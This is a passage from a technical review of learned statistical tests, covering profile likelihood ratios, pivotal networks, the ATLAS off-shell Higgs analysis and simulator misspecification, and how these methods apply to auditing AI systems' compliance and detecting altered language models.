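This stopping rule controls the precision of an estimate, which a developer needs to compare two models, but it doesn't limit the probability of a false alarm as Ville's inequality does. Stopping for precision is less dangerous than stopping as soon as a result looks significant, but it can still distort a test because the apparent precision of an estimated rate depends on the rate itself. A run that happens to begin with no refusals may look precise and stop early, which would make a system that refuses too often more likely to pass. According to the abstract, the method is more cautious with weak models, for which rare successes matter most. This should reduce a similar error in measuring capabilities.

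An auditor who wants both the savings and a valid test can simulate the whole procedure under the null hypothesis, including the stopping rule, and rank the observed result among the simulated ones. This works if the null hypothesis is simple and its simulator is accurate. Otherwise, the auditor can compute a running product of e-values alongside the estimate and use optstop to decide when to stop. The test remains valid because Ville's inequality holds for any stopping rule that uses only the results so far.

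## Experiments in which the best test is known

A trained test can hold its level and still miss departures that a better test would detect. Measuring this loss requires knowing how much power is possible, so the clearest evidence comes from problems where a formula gives the best test or something close to it. Researchers train a network on simulations alone and compare its test with the one from the formula. In the experiments by Dalmasso and colleagues described earlier, the best classifier came within 0.04 of the power of the exact likelihood ratio test. Those two problems had no nuisance parameters, but later studies have included them.

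### Learning the profile likelihood ratio

Heinrich trains a network to have the best average power when the data depend on a parameter of interest $\mu$ and a nuisance parameter $\nu$. The network receives the data and the value $\mu_0$ under test, but never $\nu$. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw a null point $(\mu_0,\nu_0)$ at random.
2. Draw a distance $c$ and take the alternatives $\mu_0+c$ and $\mu_0-c$, both with the same $\nu_0$.
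3. Simulate data at the null point, labelled 0, and at the alternatives, labelled 1.
4. Compute the cross-entropy of the network's outputs and adjust the network to reduce it.

A classifier that separates the null point from an equal mixture of the two alternatives approximates the test with the best average power against them under Wald's weighting. Heinrich's experiments have only one parameter of interest. With several, the auditor would need to know how precisely the data determine each parameter in order to draw alternatives at equal distances from the null point.

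In large samples, the profile likelihood ratio has the best average power at every distance, so the network should learn an equivalent statistic whatever distances the training uses. In Heinrich's simpler illustration of this, two observations, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are normally distributed around $\mu$ and $\nu$, with known variances and correlation. If both variances are 1, the profile likelihood ratio statistic is $(x_1-\mu_0)^2$. The second observation drops out because some value of $\nu$ can always account for it.

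If $\nu$ were known, $x_2$ would be useful, because $x_2-\nu$ would reveal part of the random error in $x_1$. With a correlation of 0.8, for example, a two-sided 5% test would detect a shift of two standard deviations with probability 0.92 instead of 0.52. The network can't gain this power because it has to work without $\nu$. If training draws $\nu$ uniformly from a very wide range, the network's ideal odds are

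$$\frac{\tfrac12\int\left[p(x\mid\mu_0+c,\nu)+p(x\mid\mu_0-c,\nu)\right]d\nu}{\int p(x\mid\mu_0,\nu)\,d\nu}=e^{-c^2/2}\cosh\bigl(c\,(x_1-\mu_0)\bigr).$$

These odds rise as $x_1$ moves away from $\mu_0$ in either direction, so they give the same test as the profile likelihood ratio. If the range of $\nu$ were narrow, $x_2$ would still carry some information about the error in $x_1$, and the network would learn a different statistic.

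Heinrich's other example is the on-off problem, in which the first count has mean $\mu s+\nu b$ and the second has mean $\nu\tau b$, with $s=15$, $b=70$ and $\tau=1$. In the earlier audit with an imperfect grader, these values would mean 70 expected false alarms in each set of transcripts and 15 extra flags from real violations when $\mu=1$. Under a normal approximation, even a good two-sided 5% test would detect those violations only about a quarter of the time.

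In both examples, Heinrich plots power against size at every threshold, and the curves for the learned statistic and the profile likelihood ratio nearly coincide. A plot of one statistic against the other also suggests that one is an increasing function of the other. Heinrich describes the agreement as very precise but gives no number for the gap, and a small loss of power could be too small to see in the plots.

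Heinrich also doesn't report the size of the test at different values of $\nu$. Dalmasso and colleagues used the same expected counts and found that two other learned statistics had coverage above or below the intended 90%, so the threshold needs a separate check. Heinrich chose these problems because large-sample theory holds for them and the profile likelihood ratio has a simple formula. Heinrich points out that the learned statistic might have better average power than the profile likelihood ratio when there is less data, but the experiments don't test this.

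### A network that looks for a pivotal statistic

Assheton (2026), in *Likelihood-free inference with nuisance parameters through normalizing flows*, compares a trained test with the profile likelihood ratio in small samples, but the training is meant to find a pivotal statistic.

The method starts from a normalizing flow, used here to turn data into standard normal variables. Assheton splits the flow into two networks. The pivot network receives a summary $x$ of the data and the parameter of interest $\psi$, and outputs a single number $z_p$. The nuisance network receives the summary and all the parameters, and outputs the remaining numbers $z_n$. Training maximises the average over simulated data sets of

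$$\ln\varphi(z_p)+\ln\varphi(z_n)+\ln\left|\det\frac{\partial(z_p,z_n)}{\partial x}\right|,$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. Without the last term, the networks could get a perfect score by sending every data set to zero. The determinant penalises them for squeezing different data sets together.

The pivot network's output, $z_p$, has to be standard normal for every value of the nuisance parameters, although the network never receives those values. If training succeeds, $z_p$ is pivotal, and the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z_p$ is a one-sided p-value.

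Assheton shows that, with unlimited simulations and a flexible enough nuisance network, training makes the p-values as close to uniform as the pivot network allows. This closeness is averaged over the parameter values used in training, so the p-values could be badly wrong for values that training rarely includes. The p-values also come directly from the network, not from a ranking among fresh simulations, so the network's errors change the size of the test.

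The training does not reward power, and a pivotal statistic can be useless. For example, the skewness of a normal sample has the same distribution whatever the mean and standard deviation. A test of the mean based on skewness would have the right size, but its power would never exceed its size.

To avoid such statistics, Assheton requires the summary to have exactly as many dimensions as there are parameters. For a normal distribution with unknown mean and standard deviation, the summary is the sample mean and sample standard deviation. The nuisance network accounts for one dimension, and the other should contain the information about the mean. If the summary also included skewness, the pivot network could use that instead of the information about the mean. Assheton calls the requirement "severely limiting". An auditor with thirty scores per response and three unknown parameters would first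 have to reduce the whole data set to three numbers, and a bad choice of numbers could discard the evidence.

The argument that the remaining dimension will be informative is partly heuristic. Assheton checked it on a toy problem that has other pivotal statistics besides the useful one. All 250 training runs converged to the useful one, although seven needed extra training to get as close to it as the rest.

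### How close the pivotal statistic came to classical tests

The one-sided t-test is the most powerful constant-size test for the mean of a normal distribution with unknown spread. Assheton compared the network's p-values with those of the t-test on 50,000 simulated samples of 3 to 100 observations. The difference was below 0.0020 for 99.5% of the samples and below 0.0033 for all of them. For a second version of the network, built so that shifting or rescaling the data does not change the result, the largest difference was below 0.0013. Errors this small hardly matter at the 5% level, but at the 0.1% level an error of 0.003 would be three times the level.

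Comparing the means of two groups is harder when their standard deviations are unknown and may differ. An auditor would face this problem when comparing the average toxicity of a certified model and its deployed version. Statisticians usually use Welch's approximate test. Assheton drew 10,000 combinations of parameters and group sizes, and simulated a million data sets for each. At the 5% level, the network's false-alarm rate had a standard deviation of 0.0032 across the combinations. Welch's rates were slightly more concentrated near 5%, but the most extreme ones were considerably further from it. The power of the two tests differed by less than 0.1 percentage points.

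The network had to handle only cases where the ratio of the two standard deviations was between 1/3 and 3, while Welch's test has no such limit. Assheton also reports that the training simulations did not properly cover the edge of the intended range, so the main results exclude the edge.

Assheton compared the network with the profile likelihood ratio test on partial biserial correlation, which measures the association between two variables, one of them recorded only as yes or no, after allowing for a third. An auditor could use it to ask whether longer prompts are more likely to be refused when their topics are equally sensitive. The model has four parameters, and the network's summary consists of three simple correlations and the share of "yes" answers. The comparison used 20 to 100 observations and two versions of the test. One takes its threshold from the chi-squared distribution, and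 the other uses the parametric bootstrap.

The chi-squared version rejected true null hypotheses too often. At the 5% level, its false-alarm rate varied more across parameter settings than the network's, with a standard deviation of 0.0054 compared with 0.0028. The bootstrap version's false-alarm rate averaged 0.050, and the network's averaged 0.049. Assheton adjusted the thresholds so that an inflated false-alarm rate could not count as extra power. After that, the network's power was 1.2 percentage points higher on average than that of either version, and about three points higher with 30 to 50 observations. The lead shrank or reversed as the sample size approached 100.

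### Why this breaks no theorem

The profile likelihood ratio is optimal only in large samples, where the log-likelihood is nearly quadratic. With 40 observations, one of the variables reduced to yes or no, and three nuisance parameters, the log-likelihood can be far from quadratic. The Neyman-Pearson lemma does not guarantee that the test is optimal here either, because the lemma applies to simple hypotheses and these are composite. Another test can therefore have more power in small samples, and the profile likelihood ratio should catch up in power as the sample grows, as Assheton found.

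The bootstrap version also had nearly the same disadvantage in power as the chi-squared version, which makes sense because the bootstrap changes the threshold but not the statistic. The network's advantage can't come from having more information either, since its four summary numbers may not contain everything in the data.

The average lead of 1.2 points is small, and Assheton has not yet measured how much the results vary between training runs. The range of parameters also widened with the sample size, which makes the trend harder to interpret. Some of the likelihood fits in the bootstrap failed to converge, about one in ten in the worst cases.

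The difference in speed is much clearer. The bootstrap needed 39 hours to produce half a million p-values, while the trained network produced ten billion in fifteen minutes, after two to four hours of training on a laptop's graphics processor. An auditor who runs the same kind of test thousands of times would benefit from the speed even if the two methods had equal power.

### A fair benchmark for a network that has to estimate

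In *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to carry out a new test in every episode. The network receives 32 labelled points from two distributions and one unlabelled point, each with 16 coordinates, and has to decide which distribution the unlabelled point came from. Its weights stay fixed between episodes, so it has to infer the right test from the examples.

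In the mean task, the two distributions are normal, with means two units apart. The midpoint and the direction from one mean to the other change from episode to episode, and the likelihood ratio depends on which side of the midpoint the new point lies on. In the variance task, both distributions are normal and centred at zero but usually have different spreads, so the likelihood ratio depends on the point's distance from zero. The benchmark is a likelihood ratio test that uses the true parameters.

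| Task | Transformer's accuracy | Accuracy with true parameters known |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 78.3% | 84.6% |
| Variance | 83.0% | 84.0% |

In the mean task, the benchmark uses the true centres of the two clouds, while the transformer has to estimate them from about 16 points each. With no other information, the best rule is essentially to average the examples from each cloud and see which average is nearer to the new point. Chaudhry and Gadkari nevertheless treat the six-point difference between the transformer and the benchmark as a sign that the network only approximates the best rule.

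We can estimate how accurate this rule is. Half the true difference between the centres is a vector of length 1. The estimated half-difference has an error whose squared length averages $16/32=0.5$. Writing $\Phi(z)$ for the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, the accuracy falls from $\Phi(1)\approx0.84$ to about

$$\Phi\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+0.5}}\right)\approx0.79.$$

The transformer's 78.3% is therefore within about one percentage point of what any method could achieve from the same examples. Estimation error reduces performance much less in the variance task, because the 16 coordinates of 16 points give 256 measurements of each spread, enough to estimate the variance with a standard error of about 9%.

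Chaudhry and Gadkari measure accuracy rather than power at a fixed size, and they do not set a threshold to control false alarms. In the variance task, the transformer ranked points almost exactly as the likelihood ratio does, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but its log odds levelled off at the extremes, and their ordinary correlation with the true log ratio was only 0.60. An auditor would have to correct such outputs before summing them over a batch.

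### When the only benchmark is other tests

Many alternatives are too broad for anyone to know the best test. *Deep-testing* (Geenens, Lafaye de Micheaux and Zou, 2026) studies one such case, testing whether two continuous variables are independent. The null hypothesis allows each variable to have any distribution, which would normally be a large nuisance, but the paper removes it by using only the ranks of the observations. Under independence every pairing of the ranks is equally likely, so a single simulator can sample exactly from their null distribution.

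The experiments used networks trained on samples of 50, 100, 200 and 400 pairs. For each sample size, there were 20,000 simulated independent samples and 20,000 simulated dependent ones with 20 different shapes, including lines, circles and spirals. One network received a coarse image of the scatter plot, another received 19 standard measures of dependence, and a third received both. The threshold for each sample size under test was set with 50,000 fresh independent samples.

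A classifier's usual cut-off of 0.5 is no substitute for calibration. For the network that received both inputs, the correct 5% threshold was 0.683 with 30 pairs and 0.003 with 400. A cut-off of 0.5 would therefore cause too many false alarms with 30 pairs and reduce power with 400.

This combined network was the strongest overall, with an average power of 0.861 over the 20 shapes at 100 pairs, compared with 0.820 for the best of 19 competing tests. A few specialised tests did better on particular shapes. For example, simple rank correlations tended to be more powerful when the relationship was a straight line. Geenens and colleagues also report how far each method falls below the best method tested for each shape. The shortfall from the highest possible power could be larger.

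*Where Does a Logistic Risk Model Fail?* by Ebrahim, Hussein and El-Kotory (2026) describes DeepGOF-1, a trained test for logistic regression, which predicts the probability of an event from several variables. The null hypothesis is that the model has the right form, and its unknown coefficients are nuisance parameters.

The test first fits the model and sorts the observations into a six-by-six grid, using the ranks of the two variables with the largest estimated effects. In each cell, it adds up the differences between the observed and predicted outcomes and divides by their standard deviation. A network then scores the resulting grid. A parametric bootstrap with 199 simulated data sets turns the score into a p-value.

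Ebrahim and colleagues checked the size of the test more thoroughly than its design required. Across 20,000 simulated data sets with 50 to 200 observations, the finished network rejected a correct model 4.95% of the time at the 5% level. They also tried Dufour's worst-case search over nuisance parameters, which guarantees the size. In one design with 100 observations, the search reduced power from 0.35 to 0.17 and took about ninety times as much computation.

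On a published benchmark, versions of the network trained for each setting had an average power of 0.637, compared with 0.734 for a projection test, which checks the prediction errors along many directions in the space of the variables. Much of the trained test's power came from the map rather than the network. On three of the benchmark's four settings, the network had a power of 0.535, while adding up the squared values in the cells had a power of 0.510.

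The network was more useful when the error involved only two of the ten variables, with an average power of 0.452 compared with 0.359 for the sum of squares. The sum of squares gives every cell equal weight, whereas the network had learned the patterns that such errors usually make. DeepGOF-1 as a whole had the highest power in 10 of the 12 settings of this kind and beat the projection test in all 12.

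An auditor can also use DeepGOF-1 to check probabilities that someone else has published. The null hypothesis is then simple, so the test is exact. In one example, the published model missed a strong U-shaped effect of one variable. DeepGOF-1 detected this with probability 0.99, while no competing test exceeded 0.42. When the model's probabilities were wrong by the same amount for everyone, tests designed for that kind of error did better than DeepGOF-1.

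### Outside the training range

The studies differ in how they treat nuisance parameters, whether they measure false alarms, and how far they depart from the training conditions.

| Study | Benchmark | Nuisance parameters | Size | Conditions outside training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinrich | Profile likelihood ratio | One | Not reported across nuisance values | Not reported |
| Assheton | t-test, Welch's test, profile likelihood ratio | One to three | Measured | Large shifts and changes of scale |
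| Chaudhry and Gadkari | Likelihood ratio with true parameters | Different in each episode | Not reported | Larger shifts of the midpoint |
| Geenens and colleagues | 19 other tests | None after ranking | Set by simulation | Six new shapes, two new sample sizes |
| Ebrahim and colleagues | Other tests for logistic models | Regression coefficients | Measured | New sample sizes and real data |

The transformers performed worst on data unlike their training data. When Chaudhry and Gadkari made the midpoints in the mean task three times as spread out as in training, accuracy fell from 78.3% to 64.7%. The best rule would still be right about 79% of the time, because moving all the points together doesn't make the task harder. Subtracting the average of the labelled examples from every point beforehand would probably have prevented most of this loss. Assheton built this kind of adjustment into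 the network for comparing two groups, and its p-values stayed accurate for means and standard deviations far outside the training range.

The networks of Geenens and colleagues did much better on new conditions. They were still the strongest tests overall on six shapes that were absent from training, and the combined network also had the highest average power at sample sizes of 30 and 300, which were not used in training. Training on many varied shapes presumably helped. But the new shapes were still patterns in a two-variable scatter plot, so the change was milder than the one an auditor would face if a model began to misbehave in an unforeseen way.

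DeepGOF-1 maintained its false-alarm rate on new data better than its power. Ebrahim and colleagues trained the final network on simulated samples of 200 observations, but its false-alarm rate stayed close to 0.05 on samples of 20 to 8,873 observations. They then simulated errors in models built on the variables from a real study of short-sightedness. The false-alarm rates in this and a second real data set were 0.048 and 0.057. In the short-sightedness data, however, the power was only 0.16 to 0.91, compared with 0.94 to 1.00 for the projection test, partly because the rule for choosing the two variables often picked the wrong pair.

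An auditor who checked only the false-alarm rate would have missed the loss of power, because simulations of the null hypothesis can't reveal it. The auditor also has to simulate plausible violations under the conditions of the actual audit and count how many the test detects.

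## Evidence from particle physics, where learned tests face many nuisance parameters

Most of the problems with a known best test had at most three nuisance parameters. Particle physics analyses often have more than a hundred, and physicists have begun to use learned likelihood ratios on real data. Nobody knows the best test for these data, so the evidence can only show whether a learned test performs better than the test it replaced and whether its error rates can be trusted.

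The largest example comes from ATLAS, a detector at the Large Hadron Collider. In *Measurement of off-shell Higgs boson production*, the ATLAS Collaboration (2025) reanalysed collisions it had already analysed with histograms. The physicists were looking for "off-shell" Higgs bosons, which have an effective mass far above the usual one. These decay into two Z bosons, which then decay into four electrons or muons. Other processes produce the same four particles without a Higgs boson, and quantum interference between those processes and the Higgs process lowers the total number of such collisions.

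### Why a single score is not enough

The parameter of interest is the signal strength $\mu$, which is 1 if the standard theory is right and 0 if there is no off-shell production. The expected number of events (recorded collisions) is

$$\mu S+\sqrt{\mu}\,I+B,$$

where $S$ is the signal, $B$ the background and $I$ the interference, which is negative. Suppose, as an invented example, that $S=10$ and $I=-15$. Then $\mu=1$ and $\mu=0.25$ both give five events fewer than the background alone, so no count of events can separate them. The physicists also need the energies and directions of the particles, and the most informative combination of these depends on which value of $\mu$ they are testing.

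The earlier ATLAS analysis reduced each event to one number and sorted the numbers into a histogram. Because of interference, a number that works well for one value of $\mu$ works less well for others. Without interference, a single well-chosen number would be enough, because the likelihood ratio would rise with it for every $\mu$. The histogram also treated all events in a bin as identical.

### How ATLAS built the test

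The new analysis uses 14 measurements of each event to estimate its likelihood ratio directly. The physicists simulated the processes that can produce the four particles and trained classifiers to tell each process from a common reference sample. As before, the classifiers' odds give the density ratios, and the reference cancels out.

A density ratio becomes unstable where the reference has almost no events, so ATLAS used a separate network to set aside the events that looked most like background. The analysis grouped these events by whether they had zero, one, or two or more jets (sprays of particles), and used only the number in each group.

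ATLAS trained between 100 and 700 networks for each of eight density ratios and averaged their estimates. No network scored an event it had trained on. The averaging matters because the network outputs enter the likelihood directly, so a poor classifier can bias the result as well as reduce the test's power. In a histogram analysis, it would only reduce power.

The measurement has 127 nuisance parameters, covering such things as the energy scale of the jets and the approximations in the theory. In principle, a classifier could take them all as inputs. In practice, ATLAS has simulations at only three settings of each parameter (its nominal value and one shift in either direction), with the other parameters held fixed. A companion paper, *An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation in ATLAS* (2025), explains how the collaboration worked around this. Further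 classifiers compare the shifted simulations with the nominal ones, which shows how much each shift changes the density of an event. A smooth curve fills in the values between the three settings, and the effects of different parameters multiply:

$$\frac{p(x\mid\mu,\alpha)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}=\frac{1}{\nu(\mu,\alpha)}\sum_j f_j(\mu)\,\nu_j\,\frac{p_j(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\prod_k G_j(\alpha_k)\,g_j(x,\alpha_k).$$

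Here $j$ indexes the processes, $\nu_j$ is the expected number of events from process $j$, and $\nu(\mu,\alpha)$ is the expected total. The factor $G_j$ describes how the nuisance parameter $\alpha_k$ changes the number of events, and $g_j$ describes how it changes their distribution. Because $f_j(\mu)$ is known from theory, the networks do not have to learn how the data depend on $\mu$. Multiplying the effects assumes that one nuisance parameter does not alter the effect of another, which physicists also assume in histogram analyses.

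Most of the nuisance parameters have been measured separately. For each of these, the likelihood includes a penalty proportional to the square of the parameter's distance from its measured value. ATLAS then computes the profile likelihood ratio as usual.

### Thresholds from simulated experiments

The chi-squared threshold is unreliable here, because interference can give the likelihood two peaks and $\mu$ cannot be negative. ATLAS instead used the Neyman construction, which sets the threshold for each value of $\mu$ from simulated experiments and builds the confidence interval from the resulting tests.

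For the test of $\mu=0$, the simulated thresholds were 1.99 and 5.18 at one and two standard deviations, while the large-sample formula gives 1.97 and 5.19. Using the formula would have made little difference here, but the physicists could not have known that without running the simulations.

These thresholds have a weaker guarantee than the ranking method described earlier, in which the auditor draws fresh data from the simulator. ATLAS draws its simulated experiments from the reference sample and uses the learned density ratios to decide how often each event appears, so any error in the ratios can affect the thresholds as well as the statistic. It does this partly because some of its simulations contain events with negative weights, which cannot be drawn at random. ATLAS also sets the nuisance parameters to their best-fitting values, as in the parametric bootstrap, so the test's size is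 not guaranteed at other values.

### Checking the learned ratios

The result therefore depends on the ratios being accurate, and ATLAS checked them in several ways.

- **Calibration.** The physicists grouped simulated events by predicted density ratio and compared the prediction with the actual ratio in each group, at $\mu=0.3$ and $\mu=1.7$. The two agreed closely.
- **Reweighting.** When they used the learned ratios to reweight events from $\mu=1$ to 0.3 or 1.7, the histograms matched simulations at those values, even for quantities that the networks had not received as inputs.
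- **A second classifier.** A new network could not tell the reweighted events from events simulated at the target value.
- **Recovery of known values.** The full analysis recovered the true $\mu$ from simulated data over a wide range. It also did so when a different program had simulated the main background.

The last check is the most convincing, because it covers the whole analysis and changing the program tests some of the simulator's assumptions. The second classifier is weaker evidence than it seems. ATLAS notes that it probes only a limited part of the possible data, and a poor classifier can miss a real difference.

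### How much sensitivity ATLAS gained

Physicists express a p-value as a significance, the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a normal distribution has that one-sided tail probability. The expected significance is the significance that typical data would give if the standard theory were true, so it measures the power of the test. The table compares the two analyses of the same four-particle data.

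| | Histogram | Learned ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Expected significance against $\mu=0$ | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Observed significance against $\mu=0$ | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Observed 68% interval for $\mu$ | 0.02 to 2.00 | 0.33 to 1.62 |
| Expected 95% upper limit on $\mu$ | 3.10 | 2.38 |

If we treat the significance as normally distributed, the power of a 5% test rises from about 0.13 to 0.37, a large gain from data ATLAS already had. The observed significance of 2.5 was partly luck, since if the standard theory is correct, a result at least that strong would occur only 11% of the time.

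A comparison that ATLAS made after adding a second set of Higgs decays shows how nuisance parameters affect the gain from learned ratios. With all nuisance parameters fixed at their best-fitting values, the upper limit on $\mu$ at about two standard deviations was 2.13 with histograms and 1.96 with learned ratios. With the nuisance parameters free to vary, the limits were 2.30 and 2.12. The learned test's limit was about 8% lower both times. This advantage is smaller than in the table partly because the histogram and learned-ratio analyses both used histograms for the added decays.

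However, this measurement is not a severe test of how well the method handles nuisance parameters. In the four-particle data, the upward uncertainty on $\mu$ is 0.75, and the limited number of events alone accounts for 0.73. The nuisance parameters would matter much more with twenty times as much data.

The comparison also depends on the choice of histogram. In a simplified simulated version of the problem, ATLAS recovered part of the lost sensitivity by choosing a different observable for each value of $\mu$, and more by increasing the number of bins from 15 to as many as 90. With enough bins, the histogram's sensitivity approached that of the learned test, though fine bins can make the results numerically unstable. CMS, the other large general-purpose detector at the collider, has used histograms with some of these improvements. The learned test therefore probably improves less on a very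 good histogram than on the earlier ATLAS one.

The learned test also requires a lot of computation. Training the networks for the simplified version, which had two nuisance parameters and 500 networks in each ensemble, took about 4,000 GPU hours.

### The objection about limited simulations

The learned ratios would have been slightly different if ATLAS had trained the networks on another set of simulations. The physicists estimated this uncertainty by resampling the trained networks, averaging each resampled group and measuring how much the resulting estimate of $\mu$ varied. Shyamsundar (2025), in *Comment on "An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation in ATLAS"*, argues that this procedure misses the uncertainty entirely. All the networks learned from the same simulations, so they share any peculiarities of that data, and resampling them measures only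 how much they differ from one another.

Shyamsundar demonstrates the problem by replacing the networks with simple averages. Take $N$ simulated values with standard deviation $\sigma$, resample them $M$ times, and let each "network" be the average of one resample plus a small training error with standard deviation $\sigma_\epsilon$. The variance of the combined estimate is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2}{NM}+\frac{\sigma_\epsilon^2}{M}.$$

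The first term is the uncertainty from having only $N$ simulations, and training more networks does not reduce it. Resampling the networks captures only the other two terms, which shrink towards zero as $M$ grows. With a million simulated values, a standard deviation of 100 and 1,000 networks, the true uncertainty is 0.1 and the estimated one is 0.0032. In Shyamsundar's run, the estimate was 4.96 and the true value was 5. This error of 0.04 is within the true uncertainty but more than ten times the estimated one.

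The algebra is correct, so the objection holds for the procedure as the companion paper describes it. The August 2025 version of that paper, dated three months after the Comment, keeps this description. However, the published measurement trained each network on a random 80% of the available events and applied a correction factor for the overlap between these training sets. The Comment does not discuss this factor. A suitable factor could repair the estimate, but ATLAS does not give its size.

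We can roughly estimate how much the problem could matter if the factor had no effect. In the toy example, averages of random 80% subsets vary by half the true uncertainty, and averaging $M$ of them divides the apparent variation by a further $\sqrt M$. At most 70 networks in an ensemble score any one event, so the estimate could be about 17 times too small. ATLAS reports a contribution below 0.01, which would become at most 0.17 and raise the total upward uncertainty from 0.75 to 0.77. This is only a guide, because networks need not behave like averages. Shyamsundar also expects the result to change little, because other uncertainties dominate.

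One remedy is to retrain the whole ensemble on each resampled set of simulations, which takes far more computation. Shyamsundar also suggests treating the trained network as a fixed summary of the data and comparing its output on the observed data with its outputs on independent simulations. This second approach is close to the ranking method, and an auditor who can draw plenty of fresh simulations should probably choose it.

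### When the simulator is wrong

None of these remedies helps if the simulator is wrong. Misspecification, a mismatch between the simulator and the process that produced the data, can make a test reject a true null hypothesis or fail to reject a false one. Suppose the auditor in the three-answer example tests 100 responses with a simulator that refuses 3% of the time instead of 5%. The threshold at the 0.05 level drops from ten refusals to seven, and a compliant system fails with probability 0.23. If the simulator refuses 8% of the time, the threshold rises to 14, and the power against a refusal rate of 15% falls from 0.94 to 0.65.

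More data makes the false alarms more frequent. With 1,000 responses and the simulator that refuses 3% of the time, a compliant system fails the test with probability about 0.94, because the test is sensitive enough to detect the simulator's error.

Physicists reduce the risk by turning known weaknesses of the simulator into nuisance parameters. They then check whether the data pull any of these parameters far from its separately measured value. ATLAS found no significant pulls among its 127 nuisance parameters. Another warning sign is a fit that determines a parameter much more precisely than the separate measurement did, because the model of that uncertainty may be too simple. Both checks can miss an error that no nuisance parameter describes.

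Anau Montel, Alvey and Weniger (2024), in *Tests for model misspecification in simulation-based inference*, propose a broader search. They create many distorted versions of the simulator, each with a different kind of error, such as a shift in one measurement or an extra component in the signal. Networks learn the log likelihood ratio between each distorted version and the original. They then use fresh simulations from the original to convert each ratio into a p-value.

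With so many tests, some p-values will be small by chance. Anau Montel and colleagues therefore record the smallest p-value in each simulated data set and compare the smallest observed p-value with them. This gives a global p-value that accounts for the number of tests and the correlations between them. They also add up the test statistics to look for many small errors at once. For normally distributed data with independent errors and one distortion per measurement, they show that this sum is equivalent to Pearson's chi-squared statistic, the classical measure of how well a model fits.

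The individual tests and the sum are sensitive to different errors. Suppose there are 100 independent, normally distributed measurements, and each procedure has an overall false-alarm probability of 0.05. The approximate powers are as follows.

| Error in the simulator | Smallest individual p-value | Sum of all the statistics |
|---|---|---|
| One measurement is off by 4 standard deviations | 0.70 | 0.29 |
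| Every measurement is off by 0.7 standard deviations | 0.24 | 0.90 |

An auditor should therefore run both and include the sum among the tests that the global p-value covers. Anau Montel and colleagues also applied their method to GW150914, the first gravitational wave detected, as a proof of concept. The method can test only for distortions that somebody has thought to simulate, so a simulator that passes may still be wrong in some other way.

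### What VERaiPHY asks for

VERaiPHY is a planned series of ten articles on the statistical validation of machine learning in physics. Its opening article, which Grosso and colleagues published in August 2026, mainly defines terms and leaves detailed advice on robustness, inference and testing to later articles. They argue that physicists must validate a method statistically instead of relying on its predictive accuracy. A narrow uncertainty band is useful only if someone has shown that it is calibrated, and a classifier that works on simulated data may fail on real data.

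Coverage is a property of the whole procedure over repeated experiments, so one successful result can't establish it. A global p-value means little unless the researchers state which tests they searched over. They should also decide before seeing the data whether to report an interval or only an upper limit, because choosing afterwards gives the wrong coverage. An AI auditor would make the same mistake by counting the refusals first and then choosing whether to presume compliance or violation.

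Grosso and colleagues also warn that common ways of comparing simulated and real data can miss certain differences. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares two cumulative distributions of a single quantity, is weak in the tails, where rare violations would usually appear. Tests that project many measurements onto random lines can fail to detect changes in the correlations between the measurements.

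### What an AI auditor can use

Much of the ATLAS procedure would work in an AI audit. An auditor can simulate the grader at a low, a central and a high error rate, learn how each change affects the data, and then fit the rate as part of the likelihood, within limits set by human-labelled responses. The calibration and reweighting checks need only simulated data. If the specification is a certified model, the auditor is in some ways better off than a physicist, because running that model simulates the null hypothesis exactly.

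A written policy is a much weaker starting point than a physics simulator. Physicists have spent decades comparing their simulators with data, and ATLAS knows the total amount of collision data to within 0.83%. But some of its uncertainties are set by convention, such as varying certain scales in the theory by a factor of two in each direction. Grosso and colleagues acknowledge that the distributions of such theory parameters can't be interpreted statistically. An auditor who has to decide how often a compliant system would ask a clarifying question faces mostly this kind of uncertainty, because no separate measurement can determine which reading of an ambiguous clause is correct.

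ATLAS used a second simulation program as a check, and the auditor can do something similar by building several simulators from different reasonable readings of the policy. If the system passes under one reading and fails under another, the policy needs clarifying before the test can be conclusive, and collecting more responses would not help. Responses from a language model are often easy to collect, so the auditor may well have enough of them for errors in the simulator to outweigh the random variation, whereas at ATLAS the random variation was larger.

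Misspecification tests are also harder to interpret in an audit, because a mismatch between the observed responses and the simulator could mean either that the simulator is wrong or that the system is not compliant. Physicists can check a simulator on control regions, parts of the data where they expect almost no signal. An auditor needs a similar check, such as giving the same prompts to a system that people have already judged compliant and scoring its responses with the same grader. If the test rejects that system too, the auditor should fix the simulator before drawing any conclusion about the system under audit.

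## Experiments on language models with known changes

When researchers alter a language model themselves, they know which version produced each response. They can count false alarms by comparing the model with itself, and measure power by comparing it with the altered version. If they have the weights of both versions, they can also calculate the most powerful test.

### The best test between two known models

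The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each of which depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. Let $p_0$ be the original model and $p_1$ the altered one. For responses $y_1,\dots,y_n$ to prompts $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the researcher adds up the differences in log-probability over all the tokens:

$$T=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t}\left[\ln p_1(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,y_{i,<t})-\ln p_0(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,y_{i,<t})\right].$$

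If the prompts come from the same source under both hypotheses, their probabilities cancel, and $T$ is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other test of the same size has more power on the same responses. Suppose the three tokens of a short response have probabilities 0.50, 0.80 and 0.60 under the original model and 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90 under the altered one. The response adds $0.18+0+0.41=0.59$ to $T$, because the altered model is 1.8 times as likely to produce it.

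Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, point out that nobody can list the probabilities of all possible responses, because the number of responses grows exponentially with length. But computing the likelihood ratio requires only the probabilities of the collected responses. The researcher can find the test's threshold by simulating batches from the original model, and its power by simulating batches from the altered one.

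The probabilities have to match how the models generate text, including the temperature. Many systems exclude the least likely tokens at each step, which gives those tokens a probability of zero. A single excluded token would then be enough to reject the null hypothesis. If a provider sends only a known share $q$ of requests to the altered model, the likelihood ratio $r$ of each response becomes $1-q+qr$.

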